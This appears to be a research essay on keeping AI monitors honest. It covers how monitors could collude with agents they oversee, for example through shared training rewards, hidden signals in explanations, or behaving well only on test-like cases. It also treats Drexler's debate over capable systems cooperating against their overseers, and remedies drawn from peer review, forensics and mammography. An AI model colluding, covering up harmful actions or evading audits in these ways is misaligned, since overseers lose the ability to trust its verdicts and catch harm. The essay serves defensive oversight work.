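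Bribery carries over less well to language models, which usually have no money to offer and no use for it. But training can have the same effect as a bribe if a developer trains the agent and the monitor together and rewards both when a task is finished, because the monitor then benefits directly from every approval. A monitor that happens to share the agent's goals also needs no bribe, since the agent's success advances the monitor's goals too. In either case, making side payments harder would not prevent collusion.

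Bonuses don't carry over straightforwardly from human supervisors to models either. A human supervisor responds to a bonus because they expect to spend it, while a model is affected only if the bonus enters its training or if it responds to promises in its instructions. But a monitor that remembers nothing between cases can't have a favour returned later, which rules out much of what sustains corruption among people.

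### Paying monitors for agreement

A developer who doesn't know the right answers might reward monitors for agreeing with each other, but this gives the monitors an incentive to collude. Suppose monitors A and B each get one point whenever their verdicts match. If each is independently right 80% of the time, their honest verdicts match 68% of the time, whereas they would match every time if both always answered "safe".

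The reward also discourages honesty in a monitor that isn't colluding. In the earlier example, 10% of actions are harmful, and each monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. When A's evidence points to danger, an honest B still has only a 38% chance of flagging the action, so A is more likely to match B by saying "safe".

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents a scoring method, *peer prediction*, that corrects this second problem. It was designed for settings such as product reviews and academic refereeing, where people may never learn the true quality of what was reviewed. The method uses one judge's report to forecast another's, and scores the first judge on how good the forecast was.

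In the example, the scoring system forecasts a 38% chance that B will flag the action if A reports danger, and a 22% chance if A reports safety. A's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to B's actual verdict. It is always negative, and closer to zero is better. If B is honest, A can expect these scores:

| A's own evidence | A reports danger | A reports safety |
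|---|---|---|
| Points to danger | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Points to safety | −0.59 | −0.52 |

A does best by reporting what its evidence shows, even when it expects B to disagree. A doesn't have to calculate anything, but it must trust the system to forecast correctly.

Peer prediction can also compensate for an outside interest in the verdict, up to a limit the developer chooses. When A's evidence points to danger, A earns only about 0.07 points more by being honest than by lying. If A gained the equivalent of one point from letting the action through, the developer would have to multiply all the scores by about 14. Scaling up the scores works much like the bonus in Tirole's model, and it requires the developer to know roughly how much A stands to gain.

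The method doesn't solve the first problem, because honesty is A's best choice only if B is honest too. If both always say "safe", each scores −0.24 every time, compared with an average of −0.56 when both are honest. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that judges could collude for higher scores. They suggest pairing reports for comparison at random after all of them are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and sending some cases to an outside expert.

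With three or more judges, the system can also subtract each judge's score from another judge's total, so that the totals always add up to zero. The judges then can't all gain points by colluding. But they could still avoid the work of looking by always saying "safe", without losing any points. Human raters are tempted to skip the work too. Staff at the news site Slashdot, which gave users points for rating comments, noticed ratings coming in faster than anyone could have read the comments.

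Peer prediction is also weaker when the judges know each other well. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal, and who may score better by taking that guess into account when reporting. If monitor A is a copy of monitor B, it may be very good at guessing B's verdict, including B's mistakes. It would then be rewarded for repeating a mistake it recognised.

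### What visibility does for colluders

Peer prediction works only if judges can't see the report they are being scored against, and price-fixing cases give a similar reason for secrecy. A cartel needs to know whether its members are keeping to the agreement, but in a sealed-bid auction, a member can undercut the others without their noticing until it is too late to retaliate. Idowu and colleagues also describe a case in which container shipping companies had publicly announced future price rises. The European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions because these helped competitors coordinate.

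Open verdicts could help AI monitors in the same way. If monitor A can see how monitor B judged an agent's last ten actions, it can reward B for approving them or punish B for objecting. Free text creates more opportunities for collusion, because an agent's explanation could contain a signal that a monitor recognises and an overseer doesn't. In experiments cited by Idowu and colleagues, language models could pass hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

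But openness also lets an honest monitor expose a dishonest one. If A falsely writes that nothing uses the database, C can check the connection records and report A to the overseer.

A developer can get both benefits because the overseer can see things that the monitors can't. The developer could record every verdict and reason, keep them from the agent and the other monitors until the case is closed, and then let an auditor read the whole record. However, C couldn't correct A before the command runs, which is a serious loss if the command deletes something that can't be restored.

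Hiding verdicts can't prevent coordination that needs no communication. Two people trying to give the same answer, "safe" or "dangerous", might both pick "safe" because it seems the obvious choice. Two copies of one model are even more likely to think alike. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that share weights with the monitored model. They found that retraining these monitors on one known kind of collusion made other kinds much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

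### Can many different systems collude?

Using many different systems, rather than copies of one, might prevent collusion. In 2022, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that developers could easily create conditions in which collusion among systems far more capable than people would be fragile. He was responding to the common worry that such systems would cooperate against their overseers, which would make it pointless to use one to check another.

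*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's later restatement, lists those conditions. Collusion is harder when there are many systems rather than a few, when they have different histories and opposed roles, when they communicate little, when they make one-off decisions rather than dealing with each other repeatedly, and when a single defection is enough to make the collusion fail. Drexler points out that developers have other reasons to want most of these conditions, such as that varied critics catch more ordinary mistakes.

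How much it helps to add monitors depends on the rule that combines their verdicts. Suppose each of nine monitors independently has a 30% chance of joining a cover-up, and any monitor that doesn't join objects. If a single objection blocks the action, the cover-up succeeds about 0.002% of the time. If the majority decides, it succeeds about 10% of the time. If all nine are copies that make the same choice, it succeeds 30% of the time under either rule.

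Critics objected that independence is the wrong assumption for very capable systems. If 20 of them would all do better by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that the people who set up the arrangement never thought of. They might do it without exchanging messages, by predicting one another's reasoning and cooperating with any system they expect to cooperate back. Other critics pointed out that developers train most large models on much the same text, so the models share a great deal of knowledge, and that it is hard to restrict communication between systems connected to the internet.

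Some defenders of the argument questioned whether the systems would want to cooperate at all. They reasoned that systems with unrelated goals compete for the same resources, so some might do better by siding with people. The critics answered that rivals can still share an interest in removing the people who might switch them all off, and can divide the gains afterwards.

In reply to the practical objections, Drexler said he was claiming only that some arrangement can prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that would fail don't refute the claim. This defence seems logically sound, but it is of limited help to a developer, who needs to know whether a particular set of monitors would prevent collusion. Drexler also accepted that developers should sometimes count several copies of a model as a single source.

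The evidence from existing systems mildly supports Drexler. According to Idowu and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they used different models. But there are few strong models to choose from, and the best ones from different companies already make many of the same errors. Debate between two models is also close to the worst case on Drexler's list, since only two parties have to cooperate. Training that rewards each side for the other's loss gives them a reason not to collude, as long as they share no larger goal.

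### Collusion rings in peer review

Computer science conferences have had to deal with collusion among human reviewers, who bid for the papers they want to review and are often authors themselves. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described how a ring of authors could exploit this system. The members tell each other the titles of their submissions, which reviewers aren't supposed to know. They hide their connections, bid for one another's papers, and write favourable reviews regardless of quality.

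The rings get around blind review by communicating outside it. Hiding authors' names makes it harder for an honest reviewer to favour particular authors, but it doesn't stop a reviewer who has already been told which paper to support. It can also make the favouritism harder to notice, because the paper's honest reviewers don't know who wrote it.

A ring also depends on getting its members assigned to the right papers. In 2020, Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed adding randomness to conferences' paper assignments and tested the idea on conference data. They could cap any reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper at 50% while keeping more than 90% of the best possible match between reviewers' expertise and papers. That result doesn't show how many rings the randomness would break up. If one member of a large ring isn't assigned the right paper, a colleague in the ring still might be.

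### Remedies from human institutions

Random assignment should be easy to use with AI monitors. A developer could keep a pool of monitors and pick one only after the agent has proposed an action, so that the agent can't aim its explanation at a particular monitor. There seems to be no direct test of whether this reduces collusion between monitors and agents. Random assignment should help most against collusion that depends on pairing a particular monitor with a particular agent, and not at all if the pool consists of copies of the same monitor.

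Rotating monitors similarly prevents long relationships. Agencies rotate inspectors because inspectors may come to share the industry's views, and because a favour is worth more to someone who will be there when it is returned. Suppose a monitor that covers for an agent takes on one point of risk and earns a favour worth five points the next time they meet. If the agent always has the same monitor, the favour outweighs the risk. If ten monitors take cases at random and only the very next case counts, the expected value of the favour falls to half a point, which is less than the risk.

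Idowu and colleagues recommend rotating both models and their partners, but present this as an untested proposal. Many AI monitors keep no memory between cases, which already provides some of the benefit. Frequent rotation also makes it harder to learn how often each monitor errs.

Rewards for reporting are meant to turn colluders against each other. In a European price-fixing case, the truck maker MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while other members paid €2.93 billion between them. An AI version might reward the first monitor to report that another had covered something up. Idowu and colleagues describe a related proposal to guarantee the revenue of the first pricing program to break from a cartel if the others try to punish it.

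However, an AI system can produce accusations with little effort. Suppose one approval in 1,000 is a cover-up, and a reporting monitor accuses 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. Only about 8% of its accusations will be true, so someone has to check them. Monitors might also take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward. A monitor that training has shaped to approve harmful actions may not be aware of any conspiracy to report. These are reasons to reward only reports with evidence that an overseer can verify, such as the connection record that A left out. It is still unknown whether such rewards make AI monitors more honest.

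The most practical way to detect collusion is to audit the monitor with actions known to be harmful. The developer mixes these into the monitor's ordinary work and counts how many it approves. If the monitor deliberately covers for 10% of harmful actions, 20 such tests have an 88% chance of including at least one cover-up. But even an honest monitor misses some harmful actions, so the developer has to look for more misses than an honest monitor would make, especially on actions by agents that the monitor might want to protect.

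Audits also make honesty cheaper in Tirole's model. If an audit has a probability $q$ of exposing a supervisor's silence, and exposure costs the supervisor $F$, the bonus only has to satisfy

$$b \ge kS - qF.$$

In the example where half of each bribe is lost, a 10% chance of a £100 penalty would cut the necessary bonus from £20 to £10. There is some evidence that penalties can work on software that learns from them. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for charging above the market average rose, and almost stopped colluding when it was large. Those programs were much simpler than language models, and the penalty applied automatically to a price that anyone could observe.

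Developers already use cases with known answers to measure ordinary misses, as Anthropic did with its permission monitor. Using them to catch collusion is harder, because a colluding monitor can hide by judging accurately whenever a case seems artificial. The test cases therefore have to look like real work. One way is to replay actions that agents really proposed and that investigators later found to be harmful, along with the original logs.

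## Procedures that blind judges first and share information later

Hiding information from a monitor protects it from being misled, but also keeps it from learning what it has overlooked. Some professions try to avoid both problems by having each judge commit to a verdict alone before seeing more information. Their procedures differ in what they hide, from whom, and for how long.

### The Delphi method

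Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to collect a group's best estimate without holding a meeting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) explains a version in which each expert answers four questionnaires. The experts first give their estimates alone. The organisers then send round a summary of the answers and invite anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) adds that the organisers never reveal who held which opinion, and that the group's answer is a statistic rather than a negotiated statement.

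The method therefore hides everyone's estimates until the first round is over, and hides names permanently. Suppose nine monitors estimate the chance that deleting the database would do harm. Eight say 10%, and the ninth, which has found the billing job, says 90%. The median is 10%, so the result of a single round would not reflect the ninth monitor's discovery. In Delphi, a facilitator asks the ninth monitor for its reasons and passes them on to the others. But having to justify its estimate also puts pressure on the ninth monitor to agree with the majority, while the eight that overlooked the job face no such pressure.

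Dalkey reported that estimates usually converge over the rounds. That is weak evidence that the method works, because people who drift towards the average also converge. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. A developer could still use Delphi's anonymous rounds but share only the monitors' reasons, since a summary of scores might anchor the monitors.

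### Fingerprints and linear sequential unmasking

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the crime scene to an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this well-known mistake to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years of experience.

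Each expert received a pair of prints that they had judged a clear match in 2000. A colleague told them it was the pair the FBI had got wrong and asked them to ignore that. Three experts now said the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one stood by the original verdict. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the story, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

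The sample was only five people, and no comparison group re-examined their old prints without the story, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports a smaller effect from a milder test. Examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments when led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The effect doesn't always favour the prosecution. In *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), background information made experts more reluctant to declare a match.

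*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, 2015) describes *linear sequential unmasking*, a procedure for limiting this kind of influence. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone, documents its features and records how confident they are in each judgment. They then see the suspect's print. They should never see information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a criminal record.

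An earlier version of the procedure let examiners revise their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues wanted tighter limits but not a ban, because the suspect's print can reveal a real oversight. They suggested capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add features but not remove them. Another option is to let examiners revise tentative judgments freely but require a blind review by someone else to change confident ones.

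The letter proposes these rules without testing them, but courts have begun to address the underlying problem. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes a 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court barred prosecutors from saying that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew them.

For an AI monitor, the command and the logs are like the crime-scene print, and the agent's justification is like the suspect's print. The monitor would record what the command will affect, with a confidence level, before reading the justification.

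### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening provides much more data. In many European programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A blinded second reader sees the images but not the first reader's decision.

The second reader finds cancers that the first one misses, but also recalls more women who don't have cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers. This raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens.

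*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readers across 1.1 million women in England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements. It also describes an earlier Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which clinics recalled every woman whose readers disagreed.

| Outcome | England, blinded | England, not blinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded |
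|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

In England, blinding was associated with slightly fewer false alarms and no clear change in the share of cancers caught. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not, so second readers who saw the recall seem to have sometimes copied it. Because a copied recall looked like agreement, the case usually skipped the third opinion that might have cancelled it. When the first reader had not recalled a woman, seeing that decision made almost no difference to the second reader's decision.

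In the Netherlands, blinding was associated with more detected cancers and more false alarms. Either reader could trigger a recall, so an independent second reader could only add recalls. The effect of hiding a verdict therefore depends on what happens when judges disagree. A developer who blocks an action whenever any monitor objects should expect something like the Dutch result, while a developer who sends disagreements to an arbiter should expect something more like the English result.

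The English differences may come from better readers at the clinics that chose to blind the second reader, rather than from the blinding itself. First readers at those clinics also recalled fewer women (5.1% against 5.3%), although they could never see the second reader's decision.

### Evidence without the conclusion

A blinded second judge gets nothing from the first. Another option is to share what the first judge found and hide only its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with people who checked facts.

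The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users. Three specially trained people had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label counted as correct. An AI rater searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence.

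The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same majority figure.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

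Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's output to help them. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied) |

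Quotations were the only help that clearly improved people's accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people much more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score also led people to repeat the AI's mistakes, but there was weaker evidence that the verdict alone had this effect.

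Reasoning probably misleads because the AI writes it to support its verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. A quotation from a web page, however, is real whatever the AI concludes from it. The researchers made this worse by sending people the sentences the AI was least sure about, on which its verdict was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 12% overall. A developer who passes only doubtful cases to a second monitor will create the same problem by attaching the first monitor's conclusion.

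Neither warnings that the AI could be wrong nor a bonus for accuracy kept people from over-relying on it. Showing them two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts did, but they were then right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. The AI wasn't trained to argue both sides, and the two outputs together were so long that people may have ignored them.

A further round with the quotations collected enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. This figure probably overstates the value of the quotations, because the people in this round had more practice than those who produced the 89.3% figure, and practice mattered a lot.

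When the researchers later repeated the tests with more practised people, those working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, with the combined system scoring 90.3% without them and 90.5% with them. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Perhaps practised people had learned to find the same evidence themselves, so they had less to gain from the AI's searches but could still be misled by its conclusions, though the study didn't test this.

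Sending difficult cases to people therefore looks like the more durable gain. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

### Smaller gains on other tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on a wider range of problems, including expert-level science questions, long documents and deception detection. On 952 test items, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best method of choosing between them scored 69.3%, or about four more right answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to show that this gain was real.

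People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those items. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

One of those tasks, which comes close to AI monitoring, used SHADE-Arena, a collection of cases in which AI agents may be sabotaging their work. The AI judge was right on 57.8% of the 64 test items and the human majority on 42.2%. People tended to spot warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI tended to catch sabotage buried in routine operations. A panel with both could be useful if the developer had some way other than the judges' confidence to decide whom to believe.

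Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on items where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was statistically unclear. People also tended to anchor on the first answer listed, even when the second was correct.

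In another condition, the AI split each problem into smaller questions and sent people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with some factual tasks but not with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. Monitors that exchange evidence could fail the same way, so a developer should ask them directly for facts that bear on whether the action is safe.

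### Deciding before seeing advice

In the DeepMind experiment, people saw the AI's help from the start. According to Jain and colleagues, research by Zana Buçinca and others indicates that people rely less on bad advice if they must make an initial decision before seeing it.

Making an initial decision doesn't fully protect judges from later influence. In the COVID-19 debate experiment, every participant gave a verdict first, and a single adviser still overturned 31% of the correct verdicts. The ICML reviewers were not noticeably swayed by whoever opened the discussion, but they were experts who had already written down their reasons in their reviews.

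The effect of committing to a verdict is harder to predict for an AI monitor. A person remembers their first answer, but a language model usually starts each run afresh, so its first verdict can influence its second only if the developer includes it in the second prompt. Including it might help the monitor resist a bad argument, or it might anchor the monitor on its own mistake. Leaving it out prevents both effects, and the developer still has a record of the verdict the monitor gave before it saw anything else. Either choice could work better, so the developer should test both.

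### One procedure for the database case

A developer could combine these ideas into a single review of the proposed deletion.

| Step | What happens | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed verdicts | A, B and C each judge the request, the command and the records they can read | All other verdicts, and the agent's justification |
| 2. Exchange of evidence | The system gives each monitor the facts that the others found, with a pointer to each record | Verdicts, scores, and who found each fact |
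| 3. Critique | A separate model reads the pooled facts and the agent's justification, and says whether it agrees with the deletion and why | The monitors' verdicts |
| 4. Second verdicts | A, B and C read everything from steps 2 and 3 and judge again, separately | The other monitors' verdicts, until the case closes |

The system records both rounds. The overseer can read the whole record at any time, but the agent can't.

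In the earlier version of the case, all three monitors allow the deletion at first, although A knows about the recent write, B about the billing job and C about the failed backup. In step 2, each monitor learns the other two facts. In step 3, the agent explains that it searched the project's code and found no references to the database. The critic replies that the billing system's code is kept elsewhere, so the search could not have covered it. In step 4, all three monitors would probably block the deletion.

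The monitors should list facts on both sides in step 1. If A passed on only worrying facts, B could guess A's verdict from the list. The pointers let B check a claim instead of trusting it. One critique is probably enough, since rebuttals added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

The confidence rule from forensic science could guard against a persuasive agent. If a monitor confidently blocks an action in step 1 and then allows it after reading the justification, a fresh monitor could judge the pooled facts without seeing the justification. If the fresh monitor also blocks the action, the case goes to a person.

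The second verdicts should decide whether the command runs, but the overseer shouldn't count them as independent, because by then the monitors have all read the same facts and critique. The first verdicts are better for measuring how often the monitors make the same mistakes.

Researchers have tested some of these steps on AI judges. Brown and colleagues compared AI judges' blind verdicts on agents' work with their verdicts after reading an outside opinion. Elasky and colleagues tested a single critique on AI judges of code, logic and mathematics, and Zanolini tested payment monitors that read different records. The case for passing on evidence without conclusions comes from DeepMind's work with human fact-checkers, and the case for restricting changes to confident verdicts comes from a forensic proposal. Support for sealing the first verdicts comes largely from evidence about mammogram readers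 and other people. How well the steps work together on AI monitors therefore has to be inferred from these separate results.

### Measuring what the second round does

Recording both rounds lets a developer calculate the correction and corruption rates directly, as long as some cases have known answers. The invented figures below show monitor A's verdicts on 1,000 test actions.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
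|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 200 | 800 |
| Right in the first round | 140 | 720 |
| Wrong verdicts put right | 24 of 60 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Right verdicts made wrong | 7 of 140 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| Right in the second round | 157 | 716 |

A's miss rate falls from 30% to 21.5%, but its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 10.5%. The correction and corruption rates are the same for harmful and harmless actions, and by the earlier formula, corrections and corruptions cancel out at a first-round accuracy of 89%. A starts below that level on harmful actions (70%) and just above it on harmless ones (90%).

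Harmful actions are much rarer in real use than in this test. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second round prevents about 0.085 misses per 1,000 actions and adds about five false alarms. It is worth having only if a miss is at least 60 times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the cost of running it. It is probably worth having for an action like deleting a customer database, but not for renaming a file.

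Some verdicts would change even if the monitor learned nothing new, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. The developer should also run A a second time on the same cases with no added information. Suppose this alone corrects 6 of the 60 misses and makes 3 of the 140 right verdicts wrong. Then asking again accounts for 3 of the 17 extra harmful actions that A caught, and the shared information for the other 14. Studies of human judges need a comparison group too, because the DeepMind raters improved a great deal just by practising.

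The same method can show which step is responsible. If the system skips the critique in a random half of the test cases, the difference between the halves measures what the critique adds. This takes many cases, because with only 60 first-round misses, a measured correction rate of 40% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 28% to 52%.

### What a second round costs

With three monitors, the full procedure takes seven model runs instead of three, and the later runs have longer inputs. In the DeepMind study, people also took longer on each sentence with every kind of help, and longest with search results alone.

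Judges may also defend their first answers. Delphi openly invites people with unusual estimates to do so, and linear sequential unmasking deliberately makes some changes harder. The small experiment on reviewers who saw a corrected paper found no sign that they stuck to their first scores, but those reviewers were shown a real correction. A second round is a waste of money if the correction rate shows that the monitor almost never changes its verdict.

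Delay matters most because a monitor has to decide before the action runs. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands in a session and can't wait for two rounds on each. One way to limit the delay is to hold a second round only when the action would be hard to undo. This is better than holding one only when the monitors disagree, as English clinics do with mammograms, because in the database case all three monitors allow the deletion in the first round. If one command in 100 gets the full procedure, the average rises only from 3 model runs per command to 3.04.

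For those commands, the system could also make the wait less of a problem. Instead of deleting the database, the agent could make a fresh backup and cut off access for a day. If the billing job fails overnight, the developer can restore access in the morning.
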